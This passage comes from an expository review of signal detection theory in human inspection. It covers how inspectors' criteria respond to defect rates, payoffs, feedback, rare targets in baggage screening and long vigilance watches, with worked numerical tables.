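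Suppose Inspector C, whose d' is 1.68, follows this reasoning exactly and moves from batches with 50% defects to batches with 20% defects. After each batch, C assumes the defect rate equals the share of items rejected and sets the best beta for that rate.

| C's estimate of the defect rate | Beta | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 80% | 20% | 32% |
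| 32% | 2.1 | 65% | 9.9% | 21% |
| 21% | 3.8 | 52% | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| 14.5% | 5.9 | 41% | 2.9% | 10.6% |
| 10.6% | 8.4 | 33% | 1.8% | 8.1% |

In the third batch, C's estimate of the defect rate is almost right and beta is close to the best value of 4. But at that cut-off C misses nearly half the defects and rejects few good items, so C rejects only 14.5% of the batch. C takes this as evidence that the defect rate has fallen again. The process continues until C rejects almost nothing.

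Inspector A, whose d' is 2.49, would not have this problem. A's estimate of the defect rate would settle at about 17%, and A would keep catching about 73% of the defects, because a more sensitive inspector's rejects reflect the true rate more accurately. Embrey similarly says that these considerations matter only when defects are hard to see.

C would also escape the spiral by raising log beta only half as far as the estimate implied. The share of rejects would then settle at about 23% and the hit rate at about 68%. In the earlier experiment, Embrey's subjects moved their criteria about half the recommended distance, even with feedback, so the loop may have been weaker in practice than in the table.

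Feedback breaks the loop because it includes the missed defects as well as the detected ones. Sims's finding that people's estimates followed their own rejections supports the first part of Embrey's account. But Embrey did not ask his subjects to estimate the signal probability. Their criteria also rose during the sessions of Experiment 4, when the probability was constant, so the continuing rise in Experiment 5 could be the same drift.

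### Did sensitivity change too?

Three of Embrey's sensitivity indices seemed to change within the sessions of Experiment 5, and the pattern differed between sessions. The three were the ordinary d', the Pollack–Norman index, which estimates sensitivity from one pair of rates, and the Altham–Hammerton index, which uses the ratings. The other two, d'e and the area under the ROC curve, showed no significant change. Embrey trusted these two because they do not depend on equal spreads, and he called the apparent changes in the others an artefact.

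The explanation works well for d'. Signal trials again gave more variable evidence than trials without a signal. Embrey puts the average ratio of the variances at 2.56, so the standard deviations differed by a factor of 1.6. (He used the word "variance" for a standard deviation in his bubble-chamber study, so the true difference may be larger.) The example above used the same factor. In it, an ideal inspector who moves from a beta of 1 to a beta of 4 lowers the hit rate from 71% to 52% and the false-alarm rate from 13% to 2.7%. The standard formula then gives a d' of 1.67 before the move and 1.97 after it, although the curves have not moved. The subjects' criteria rose by different amounts in the three sessions, so the ordinary d' should also have risen by different amounts.

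Embrey doesn't explain why the Altham–Hammerton index also changed. He supports his conclusion by saying that signal probability does not normally affect sensitivity, but the experiment was supposed to test that claim. The two indices he relied on were also imprecise. In a block with 20 signals, a measured area of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.06, so a moderate change could go undetected.

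In Zunzanyika and Drury's 1975 experiment, both d' and the criterion changed with the defect rate, which is harder to reconcile with a constant sensitivity. Unequal spreads could again be responsible, although the test with the four rating boxes had found no sign of them. If the spreads were nearly equal, moving the criterion should not have changed d', so the change in d' needs another explanation.

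The evidence from the ratings is weak, because a non-significant difference does not prove that the spreads were equal. A more recent conference abstract, *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, also describes an effect of signal probability on d'. In the experiment, 56 people watched a stream of grey-scale images and responded to those that stayed on screen for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8.

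Sensitivity may depend on the defect rate in some tasks but not in others. Embrey's subjects looked at one known spot for a quarter of a second, and the signals were never rarer than one in ten. An inspector who has to search a large or cluttered item can also stop looking too soon, which may become more likely when defects are very rare. Baddeley and Colquhoun tested rates as low as 2%, which is closer to conditions in many factories, and still attributed the change to the criterion.

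### Training people to follow the defect rate

If feedback and warnings help, inspectors might also learn to adjust by themselves. Embrey tested this in a later experiment with 20 people, who looked at slides made from real Ilford film. Some slides showed "insensitive spots", tiny points where the coating had not stuck to the film. He compared several training methods, then tested them in sessions with a constant defect rate and sessions with a changing one.

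The trainees whose criteria later moved closest to the optimum had trained at a constant defect rate. During training, the computer indicated before each slide whether it contained a defect, indicated afterwards whether they had been right, and gave them their score. Embrey's explanation for why a constant rate prepared people better for a changing one is that it becomes a reference point. People find it easier, on this account, to judge whether defects are more or less common than usual than to estimate their frequency without a reference.

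This explanation would also help explain a puzzling result in his earlier experiments. Subjects who knew that the probability would be "low" for a whole session, but had no feedback, hardly moved their cut-offs, while subjects who were warned only of an unspecified change moved theirs a great deal. The second group could compare the later trials with the 200 they had just seen.

The training result is tentative because the comparison between methods had only four degrees of freedom for estimating random error, and the trainees' gain in points, which better cut-offs should have produced, was not statistically significant. A reference point can also mislead, as it may have done when Embrey's subjects had completed 2,000 practice trials at 50% and been told that nothing would change.

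## Payoffs: do inspectors choose the criterion that pays best?

Embrey varied the defect rate and what people knew about it. The best beta depends just as much on the payoffs. A factory can change the payoffs more easily than its defect rate, by telling inspectors what a missed defect costs.

### What the best criterion demands

Suppose Inspector A, whose d' is 2.49, examines 1,000 items, of which 5% are defective. Correct decisions earn nothing and errors cost money. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the best beta is 19, as in the 5% lot of wires. At that beta, A would find only 26 of the 50 defects and throw away 7 good items.

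If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the payoffs exactly offset the rarity of defects and the best beta is 1. A should now catch 89% of the defects and reject 11% of the good items. More than two-thirds of A's rejects would be good, but the factory would still be better off than if A rejected fewer items.

The table gives the best rates for A and for Inspector C, whose d' is 1.68.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best beta | A: H | A: F | C: H | C: F |
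|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 52% | 0.8% | 18% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 76% | 3.7% | 52% | 5% |
| 19 | 1 | 89% | 11% | 80% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.19 | 97% | 28% | 97% | 56% |

C should change behaviour far more than A, from rejecting almost nothing to rejecting more than half of all items. To do this unaided, C would need to know the defect rate, the costs and how poor C's own evidence is.

People usually move their cut-off in the right direction but not far enough. Human factors researchers call this sluggish beta. Others call it conservatism, which *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) defines as a cut-off between the neutral point and the best one. The word can mislead, because a "conservative" inspector in this sense may reject too readily. When defects are rare and errors cost the same, such an inspector throws out too many good items.

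### Ten people and simulated chips

In *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?*, Chi and Drury (1998) had ten people examine the numbers printed on integrated-circuit chips in computer-generated pictures and accept or reject each chip. They varied the defect rate and the payoffs and compared the decisions with five models, each of which assumed that the inspector tries to get the best result. They wanted a model good enough to help engineers decide which inspection jobs to give to people and which to machines.

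The best fit came from an expected utility model modified to allow for sluggish beta. An expected utility model replaces the stated payoffs with what each outcome is worth to the inspector, who may care more about missing a defect than the points system implies. The modification lets the criterion move less than would be optimal even for those private values.

The worked example in the table suggests why the model needed the modification. It shows the betas of an imaginary inspector at three defect rates, with equal stated costs. In the "private values" column, a miss matters three times as much to the inspector as a false alarm. In the "half movement" column, log beta moves only half as far from zero as the formula predicts.

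| Defect rate | Payoff formula | Private values | Half movement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.3 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 19 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

As with the wires, private values lower every beta by the same factor, so the beta at 5% defects is still 19 times the beta at 50%. If an inspector moves the criterion only half as far as the optimum requires, the ratio falls to 4.4. An experimenter who tested only one defect rate could not tell the two explanations apart, because either could produce a low beta. Testing several defect rates separates them, because fixed private values cannot change the ratio.

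The evidence is modest. Ten people is a small group for ranking five models, and the best of the five may still fit badly. If Chi and Drury estimated the sluggishness from the same decisions they used to judge the fit, the modified model also had more freedom to match the data. Most importantly, the modification describes the shortfall but does not explain it.

Chi and Drury also gave their subjects the Matching Familiar Figures Test, in which a person picks out the exact copy of a drawing from several near-copies. The modified model tended to fit best for people classed as accurate on the test. Careful people may simply decide more consistently, which would make any model of this kind fit them better. With ten subjects, one or two people could create or erase the relationship.

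Payoffs should also affect how long an inspector looks before giving up. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) had ten students inspect printed circuit boards under different defect rates and costs, and found that they searched the boards systematically. *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* later modeled search together with the decision that follows it. In that model the best search settings do not depend on the best decision settings, so a manager could in principle set the search time without knowing the cut-off.

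### Rewards move people less than defect rates do

The shortfall also appears in larger groups. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* tested about 200 people in each of four conditions that manipulated expectation or reward. The cut-offs moved significantly in all four conditions, but stopped short of the position that would have earned the most.

Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, note that people come closer to the best criterion when one stimulus is more common than when one answer pays more. The formula doesn't predict this difference, because base rates and payoffs affect the best beta in the same way. The best beta is 4 for a batch with 20% defects and equal stakes, and also for a batch with 50% defects in which the stakes are four times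 as high on a good item as on a defective one.

In the first batch, the most profitable cut-off also gives the most correct decisions, but in the second, the inspector has to make more mistakes to earn more. Inspector A would fall from 89% correct to 86%, and C from 80% to 73%. Anyone who dislikes being wrong will stop before that point. If inspectors do, telling them the defect rate will shift their cut-offs further than telling them the costs.

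### Do people misjudge the probabilities?

An inspector who overestimates how common rare defects are will set beta too low, even when following the formula correctly. Sims's subjects estimated the defect rates of circuit boards as less extreme than they were. People may also neglect a rate they know. In *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports*, a "lead" stimulus gave people prior information about the target they had to judge. The experimenters kept the total information the same across conditions but varied how much came from the lead and how much from the target. The odds of a correct answer were about 11% lower when the lead carried more of the information, so people gave the prior information too little weight.

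Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, tested whether such distortions are large enough to explain sluggish beta. Their subjects had to say which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint pattern, while the probability and the reward for each side varied. Beforehand, the subjects chose between pairs of lotteries, which let Ackermann and Landy estimate how each person distorts probabilities and money. They used two standard formulas, in which γ and α differ from person to person:

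w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

u(V) = V^α

Here w(p) is the weight a person gives to probability p, and u(V) is the subjective value of amount V. Dividing w(1 − p) by w(p) gives the odds raised to the power γ. Ackermann and Landy started their estimates from a γ of 0.5 and an α of 0.65, which were reasonable guesses based on earlier studies. With those values, odds of 19 to 1 feel like 4.4 to 1, and a reward 19 times as large feels 6.8 times as large. Someone who had these distortions but otherwise made the best choices would look sluggish.

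Ackermann and Landy worked out the best cut-off for each person given how that person distorted probabilities and values. The actual cut-offs were still not close to it, so these distortions explain at most part of the shortfall. The test has two weaknesses. The lotteries stated their probabilities, whereas an inspector usually has to learn the defect rate from experience. Ackermann and Landy also excluded six people whose lottery choices they could not model, including one who had simply calculated the expected winnings and might have set a better cut-off.

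### Do people match rejects to defects?

An inspector who knows that 20% of the items are defective may feel they should reject about 20%. Psychologists call this probability matching. In 1978, Craig asked whether a drift towards it could explain the fall in detections on long watches.

Inspector A already matches in a batch with 20% defects. Out of 1,000 items, A rejects 160 defective ones and 40 good ones, a total of 200, which equals the number of defects in the batch. A's beta is 2.7, while the best beta with equal costs is 4. In a batch with 5% defects, A could match by catching 65% of the defects and rejecting 1.8% of the good items. A's beta would then be 8.3, while the best is 19. In both batches, log beta moves 72% of the way from zero to its best value. For C, whose evidence is poorer, it moves about 60% of the way. Matching therefore produces sluggish beta even in people who know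 the defect rate exactly.

But the matching rule does not include payoffs. An inspector who only matched would keep the same cut-off whether the penalty for a miss was equal to the penalty for a false alarm or 100 times as large. People do shift their cut-offs in response to rewards, but not far enough.

Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, discuss a variant in which people choose each response with a probability equal to its chance of being correct. An inspector who thinks an item is 70% likely to be defective would reject such items 70% of the time. The overall share of rejects still equals the defect rate, but the inspector may respond differently to identical evidence. If 5% of items were defective, an inspector as sensitive as A would catch about 52% of the defects and reject 2.5% of the good items. The standard formula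 would give a d' of 2.0 instead of 2.49, so the effect of this decision strategy would look like lower sensitivity.

Research on animals offers a rule that does include rewards. The matching law, which Richard Herrnstein proposed, holds that an animal divides its responses between two options in proportion to the rewards it has obtained from each:

R₁ / (R₁ + R₂) = Rf₁ / (Rf₁ + Rf₂)

R counts the responses to an option and Rf counts the rewarded ones. A generalised version of the law raises the ratio of rewards to a power. When the power is below 1, the animal responds less strongly than the rewards warrant, as a sluggish inspector does. Koß and colleagues built a model in which the cut-off shifts a little after each trial and settles where such a law predicts.

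Animals can be better than people at choosing the criterion that pays best. In *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025) trained four rats to sort sounds into low and high, and varied how often each sound occurred and how often a correct answer earned a reward. The rats adopted the criteria that earned the most reward in every condition, and so did pigeons in a similar visual task. The animals learned from rewarded choices but not from unrewarded ones.

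The rats typically had ten sessions of about 500 trials in each condition, and they learned the outcome immediately after each trial. An inspector may see as many items in a few days but seldom hears whether a decision was right. The comparison suggests that people are sluggish in adjusting their criterion partly because they have poor opportunities to learn, although nobody has trained inspectors the way the rats were trained.

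The formulas for d' and c assume that the cut-off stays still, so a cut-off that shifts from trial to trial also lowers measured sensitivity. If A's cut-off varied from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.5, the measured d' would fall to 2.23. If a change in payoffs made the inspectors' cut-offs less steady, an experimenter could therefore record a lower d' even though their eyesight was the same.

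### Do the payoffs change too little to notice?

Green and Swets pointed out in 1966 that payoffs hardly change near the best cut-off, so a person has little reason to find it exactly. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives a formula for the average payoff, or expected reward, which adds up the values of the four outcomes, each weighted by how often it occurs. If each error has a value of −1 and each correct decision a value of 0, the loss is the number of errors. The table gives this loss for A with 1,000 items and 5% defects.

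| Beta | Missed defects | Good items rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 101 | 107 |
| 4.4 (half movement) | 13 | 32 | 44 |
| 8.3 (matching) | 17 | 17 | 35 |
| 19 (best) | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| 50 | 31 | 2 | 34 |
| Accept everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.)

At any beta from 8.3 to 50, A makes at most four more errors per batch of 1,000 than the minimum. Chance alone would change the total by five or six errors from one batch to the next, so A could not learn from the results which beta was better.

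When 5% of items are defective, an inspector who moves the cut-off only halfway to its best position loses most of the benefit of inspection. That inspector makes 95.6% correct decisions, compared with 96.9% at the best cut-off and 95% from accepting everything without looking. Per 1,000 items, inspection prevents 6 errors at the halfway cut-off and 19 at the best one. The curve is therefore flat if we measure the total payoff but steep if we measure what inspection adds. Stopping halfway matters little with 20% defects, where the inspector makes 84 errors per 1,000 items, compared with a minimum of 78 and 200 from accepting everything. The flat curve is a good explanation of why inspectors move the cut-off too little at moderate defect rates, and a weaker one when defects are rare.

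A tone experiment that Locke and Robinson reanalysed gives similar figures for payoffs. People had to tell a high tone from a low one, and a correct "high" earned four times as much as a correct "low". With a d' of 3.5, the best criterion was −0.4. A control group averaged −0.13, while people with low mood or anxiety averaged +0.05 and so leaned slightly towards the answer that paid less. On the clear tones, the controls' criterion would lose about 0.4% of the available reward and the other group's about 1.3%. The experiment also included a tone halfway between the two, which the experimenters scored at random as high or low. On that tone the controls' criterion would lose about 10% and the other group's 18%, yet neither group's average reached the best criterion.

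Ackermann and Landy found that the best predictor of each subject's cut-off was how steeply the subjective gain rose as the cut-off moved away from the neutral position. People seemed to shift their cut-off according to how much the shift would earn them, without locating the point where the gain was highest.

People who moved their criterion in proportion to the steepness of the payoff curve would fall much further short of the best criterion when defects were hard to see. With 20% defects and equal costs, the best criterion for someone with a d' of 0.5 is 2.77, five times as far from neutral as A's 0.56, but their payoff curve is only about twice as steep at the neutral point.

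### Adding a second inspector

Factories often inspect items twice, although the second inspector usually catches a smaller share of the defects. In *The Two-Inspector Problem*, Drury and colleagues (1986) modelled both inspectors as sluggish signal detectors and used a computer program to find the payoffs for each that gave the best result for the pair.

Suppose 1,000 items include 100 defects, and a second inspector checks the items that the first one passes. A miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, and both inspectors have a d' of 2.49 and judge each item independently. The first inspector, following the payoff formula, catches 79 defects and rejects 41 good items. Only 2.4% of the items left for the second inspector are defective, which raises the best beta from 3 to 13.6. At that beta, the second inspector should catch only 12 of the remaining 21 defects, or 58%, despite having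 the same d'. A manager who expected 79% could mistake this for poor work.

| Arrangement | Missed defects | Good items rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| One inspector | 21 | 41 | 105 |
| Second inspector copies the first's cut-off | 4 | 81 | 94 |
| Second inspector adjusts to the lower defect rate | 9 | 51 | 77 |
| Payoffs set for each inspector, either can reject | 12 | 32 | 68 |
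| Payoffs set for each inspector, both must reject | 13 | 24 | 62 |

The saving from 77 to 68 comes from changing the first inspector's payoffs. A defect that the first inspector misses still has a 65% chance of being caught, so the miss costs little more than a false alarm. The first inspector should therefore treat the two errors as about equally serious and require stronger evidence before rejecting an item. No one checks after the second inspector, who should use the full cost of three for a miss. Giving both inspectors the same instructions leads to good items being rejected unnecessarily.

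In the last row, the second inspector instead examines only what the first has rejected. The first should now reject freely, turning down 93% of the defects and 16% of the good items, because the second can accept the good items among them. The second examines about 240 items, of which 39% are defective, so defects are no longer very rare.

Moving from one arrangement to the other cuts the cost by about 9% here. *The Two-Inspector Problem* likewise reports that how the inspectors were combined changed the system's performance by only 5 to 10%, and that their sluggishness mattered even less. The optimised payoffs probably explain the second result. If an inspector moves log beta only half as far as is optimal for the payoffs, the program can set payoffs for which the optimal shift is twice as large. The ranking of the options also stayed the same when incoming quality changed, as long as the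 program reset the payoffs for each inspector.

A factory would find this hard to copy. It would have to know how sluggish each inspector was and convince the inspectors of false costs. The calculation above also assumes that the two people make independent mistakes. Inspectors with the same training and lighting tend to miss the same faint defects, so the second adds less than the table shows, whatever the payoffs.

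### When one inspector is a machine

A camera system that accepts and rejects items makes the same two kinds of error as a person, so Sylla's *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* applied the same model to both and examined ways to combine their strengths.

An engineer can set a machine's cut-off directly instead of influencing it through payoffs. Suppose a machine with a d' of only 1.68 replaces the first inspector in the last example. If the machine flags items generously and a person examines only the flagged ones, the best settings give a cost of 90, against 105 for the person alone. The machine flags 94% of the defects and 47% of the good items, so the person examines about 510 items instead of 1,000. If either the machine or the person can reject an item, the best cost is 96 and the person has to examine nearly everything. Even a poor machine can be useful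 as a first filter, provided that its cut-off is far more lenient than the best one for a machine working alone.

About 18% of the flagged items are defective, almost twice the rate in the original batch, so the person needs a lower beta than before. A machine and a person may be less likely than two people to miss the same defects, which would make the pair's results better than these figures.

### Sampling plans for an inspector who adjusts

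Many factories inspect a sample from each lot and use the result to accept or reject the whole lot. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* (1995) drops the usual assumption that inspectors' error rates are constant. Its model instead uses lability, a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully an inspector adjusts the criterion, with sluggish inspectors between the two ends.

Suppose an inspector with A's sensitivity checks 50 items from each lot, and the lot is accepted if the inspector rejects no more than two. Both errors cost the same. An inspector with a lability of 0 keeps A's usual rates of 80% and 5%, while one with a lability of 1 uses the best beta for each lot.

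| Inspector and plan | Chance of accepting a lot with 1% defects | Chance of accepting a lot with 10% defects |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, up to two rejects | 99% | 11% |
| Lability 0, up to two rejects | 45% | 4% |
| Lability 1, up to two rejects | 99.9% | 23% |
| Lability 1, up to one reject | 98% | 9% |

An inspector who never adjusts the criterion condemns more than half of the good lots, because false alarms alone often exceed the limit. One who does adjust it passes twice as many bad lots as a perfect inspector would, but lowering the limit from two rejects to one corrects this almost completely. The 1995 paper makes the similar general claim that an imperfect inspector can compensate for errors by shifting the criterion in the direction the theory specifies, and that a planner who knows the errors can design the sampling plan around them.

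According to that paper's abstract, misses increase and false alarms decrease as defects become more common, which is the reverse of what the payoff formula gives. The example follows the formula and assumes that the inspector knows roughly how good each lot is before sampling it. Without that knowledge, even a willing inspector cannot adjust the criterion, and the usual purpose of sampling is to find out how good the lot is.

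## Baggage screening and long watches: does sensitivity also fall?

In the experiments so far, people responded to a new defect rate or new payoffs mostly by moving their cut-off, and the changes in d' were small or open to another explanation. But sensitivity could also fall when targets are rare or watches are long, because people may stop looking carefully. Airport screeners and doctors who read mammograms look for things that appear in fewer than one case in a hundred, and people on long watches detect fewer signals as time passes.

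### Rare targets in simulated baggage

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had twelve people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Each person saw only about 20 tools in 2,000 trials at the lower rate. It is impossible to tell from the miss rate alone why people missed them. Suppose they had also raised false alarms on 7% of the tool-free pictures at the higher rate, which would make d' 2.95. A hit rate of 70% at the lower rate would then go with about 0.8% false alarms if they had only become stricter about reporting a tool, and with 30% if they had only lost sensitivity.

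*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe and others, 2007) used a harder baggage search in which people did make false alarms. As targets became rarer, misses rose and false alarms fell. Sensitivity stayed roughly constant while the criterion became much stricter.

People who press "no" hundreds of times in a row may press it by habit even when they have seen the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last response, and most of the extra misses that occur when targets are rare disappeared. However, their search task was fairly easy. With realistic X-ray images, neither slowing people down nor letting them correct themselves eliminated the extra misses.

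The misses might also occur because people trade accuracy for speed when giving frequent "no" answers. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested this by making 98% of the simulated bags contain a target. If frequent answers become hasty, people should have rushed their "yes" answers. Their "yes" answers were no faster, though, and their rare "no" answers became much slower. They also made more false alarms, as a lenient cut-off would produce.

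In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert varied the share of targets in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to say "no" followed the wave, but d' and the time taken to say "yes" did not change. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that the frequency of targets separately affects how much evidence a person needs before calling an object a target and how long the person searches before giving up. A single cut-off for the whole bag could not explain both results.

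### What early stopping does to d' and c

People give up sooner when targets are rare. In the 2005 experiment, they abandoned the search in less than the average time needed to find a target. Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011), in *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, also describe more misses and shorter searches when targets are rare.

A simple model shows what this does to the two measures. Suppose each bag holds ten objects, one of which may be a weapon. A screener examines the objects one at a time in random order and rejects the bag as soon as one looks more suspicious than a cut-off, measured in standard deviations above the average harmless object. The screener's d' for single objects is 3. The last four columns describe whole bags, because an experimenter records only the verdict on each bag.

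| Objects examined before giving up | Cut-off for each object | F | H | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 21% | 87% | 1.95 | −0.15 |
| 6 | 2 | 13% | 57% | 1.30 | +0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.3% | 51% | 2.23 | +1.10 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.1% | 41% | 2.06 | +1.27 |

The screener who stops after six of the ten objects has the same eyesight and the same cut-off as the one who examines them all. But the formulas give the screener who stops early a lower d' and a stricter criterion, as they did for the hook inspector who never looked at some of the defects.

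Requiring stronger evidence for each object raises the measured d' a little, from 1.95 to 2.23, because the evidence from bags with and without weapons has unequal spreads. A screener who uses this stricter cut-off but also gives up after eight objects has a d' of 2.06, close to the starting value. The two changes can cancel out, so a constant d' does not prove that people searched as thoroughly as before.

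Response times help to distinguish a stricter cut-off from giving up the search early. The time to clear a bag depends on how many objects the screener examines, so giving up after six objects instead of ten takes about 60% of the time, while a stricter cut-off leaves the time unchanged. Wolfe and Van Wert found that the time to say "no" moved along with the criterion, which suggests that their subjects changed both their cut-off and when they gave up. An airport could make the same check by recording how long its screeners spend on the bags they clear.

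### What the baggage studies show together

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which 1–30% of trials contained a target and searches in which 40–60% did. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity was lower by 0.13 standard deviations (−0.11 to 0.37), so the average difference in sensitivity could easily be zero.

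These figures are in standard deviations of people's scores, not units of d'. If d' varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.6, the upper end of the interval would be a loss of about 0.2 in d', which is small compared with the change in criterion. The results behind the average also differ between tasks. Caruso and colleagues estimate that a new study could find d' anywhere from 0.66 standard deviations higher to 0.92 lower when targets are rare. They think such differences are more likely due to other features of the task.

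Studies with larger measurement errors tended to report larger shifts in criterion, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to real differences between the studies and doubt that missing results could reverse such a large effect. Missing data also affects the null result for d', since fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough information to include.

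For studies that supplied raw data, Caruso and colleagues corrected hit and false-alarm rates of 0 and 1 with the 1/(2N) rule, which Hautus found could err in either direction. In a session of 500 trials, a person who makes no false alarms gets a corrected false-alarm rate of 0.10% if 2% of trials contain a target and 0.20% if half do. This difference raises d' by about 0.2 when targets are rare. A person who finds every target gets a corrected hit rate of 95% with ten targets and 99.8% with 250, which lowers d' by about 1.2 when targets are rare. Any study with many perfect scores could therefore show a change in d' even if nobody's sensitivity changed.

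Feedback after every trial increased the shift in criterion by almost one standard deviation. Embrey's subjects also shifted their criterion further when they had feedback. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn how rare the targets are. Since screeners usually get little feedback, Caruso and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies may overstate the shift that occurs in working conditions. They found no effect of feedback given once per block, the kind Embrey used, but that result rests on six comparisons from one publication.

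Experimenters can also make the criterion more lenient without changing the pictures. Wolfe and others did this in 2007 by inserting short blocks with many targets and full feedback between long blocks with few targets and no feedback. The more lenient criterion lasted into the long blocks. Kunar and others (2025) gave people exaggerated feedback about their misses in a mammogram task, and they became too ready to report cancer. These results fit the view that the misses come largely from expectations.

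The payoff formula gives a stricter criterion when targets are rarer, so expecting few targets is not in itself a mistake. That strictness is dangerous at an airport because missing a weapon is far worse than searching an innocent bag. Training does not remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 study, cites evidence that radiologists and airport security officers also show the low-prevalence effect.

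Most of the pooled comparisons used target rates between 2% and 5%, and none went below 1%. In routine mammography, about 0.3% of cases contain a cancer. The conclusion that sensitivity holds steady is therefore weakest at the low rates that matter most to screeners.

### Why people detect less as a watch goes on

In 1948 Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for occasional signals detect fewer of them after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have long disagreed about its cause. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to two papers published in 1963.

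Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people's criteria become stricter during a watch, although detections in their experiment had not declined. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch a clock hand for brief pauses and found that d' fell. In 1965, Broadbent and Gregory showed people a flash every 3.5 seconds, with some flashes slightly brighter than the rest, and again found no fall in d'. Baddeley and Colquhoun also found no change in d' during 40-minute watches, but their subjects' criteria became stricter, more so when signals were rare.

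By 1977 Swets had reviewed about 30 more studies and reported that a stricter criterion often accounted for the whole decline. When d' did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%. A drop of that size would cut Inspector A's hit rate from 80% to about 63% at the same false-alarm rate.

One reason people adopt a stricter criterion is that they learn how rare the signals are. Craig compared the number of responses with the number of signals in 30 published studies. People responded too often at first, then cut their responses towards the number of signals, which lowers both hits and false alarms. On this account, people who have practised with many signals start the watch too lenient and then correct themselves. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) discusses another view, that people become stricter to avoid errors as their motivation and effort change.

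A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues contradicted the earlier reviews. It covered 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71. See and colleagues concluded that loss of sensitivity was much more common than researchers had believed.

That effect size is the fall in sensitivity divided by the typical random variation in people's change over time, so it measures how consistently d' fell more than how far. If that variation was 0.3, an effect size of 0.71 would mean d' fell by only about 0.2.

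Many of the underlying estimates of d' may also be wrong, because people on watch make so few false alarms. Suppose a person with a d' of 3.5 sees 40 signals and 200 non-signals in each block of a watch. In the first block, the person's cut-off gives a true hit rate of 77% and a true false-alarm rate of 0.3%. By the last block the cut-off is stricter, and the rates are 60% and 0.06%. About half the time, the person makes no false alarms in either block. The log-linear correction then gives the same false-alarm rate, 0.25%, for both blocks. The estimated d' falls from about 3.5 to about 3.1, although only the cut-off has moved.

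Thomson and others (2016) tested this explanation by asking people to respond to names of four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which were easier to confuse with the targets and so caused more false alarms. When Thomson and others calculated d' from every response, it seemed to fall in both groups. When they used only responses to the targets and the confusable words, d' stayed the same and the criterion became stricter.

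This shows that an apparent loss of sensitivity can come from the criterion, but it is only one experiment, it used words, and critics objected to its theory and method. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm rates can create a false decline in d'. But they think this doesn't justify rejecting every decline, and they note that Thomson and others ignored much of the earlier research.

In Klein and Feltmate's own experiment, A', the sensitivity index that doesn't assume normal curves, also fell during the task, from 0.905 to 0.886. Participants' criterion also became stricter, which could explain this small drop because A' makes a stricter person look less sensitive. McCarley and Yamani confirmed this problem in simulations at several levels of true sensitivity.

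### Separating lapses of attention

A person on watch may also look away, daydream or fall asleep, a possibility Jerison and Pickett raised in 1963. If Inspector A attended to only 80% of the items and accepted the rest without looking, the hit rate would fall from 80% to 64% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 4%. The formulas would then give a d' of 2.11 instead of 2.49 and a criterion of +0.70 instead of +0.40. Lapses therefore distort both measures in the same way as an unfinished search.

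Researchers can separate lapses from changes in criterion or sensitivity by using signals of several strengths. They plot the percentage of "yes" answers against signal strength, which gives a psychometric curve. The table shows invented percentages for a person at the start of a watch and for three ways their performance could change.

| Signal strength | Start of watch | Stricter cut-off | Lower sensitivity | Lapses on 20% of trials |
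|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 31% | 27% | 40% |
| 3 | 84% | 69% | 54% | 67% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% | 79% | 78% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

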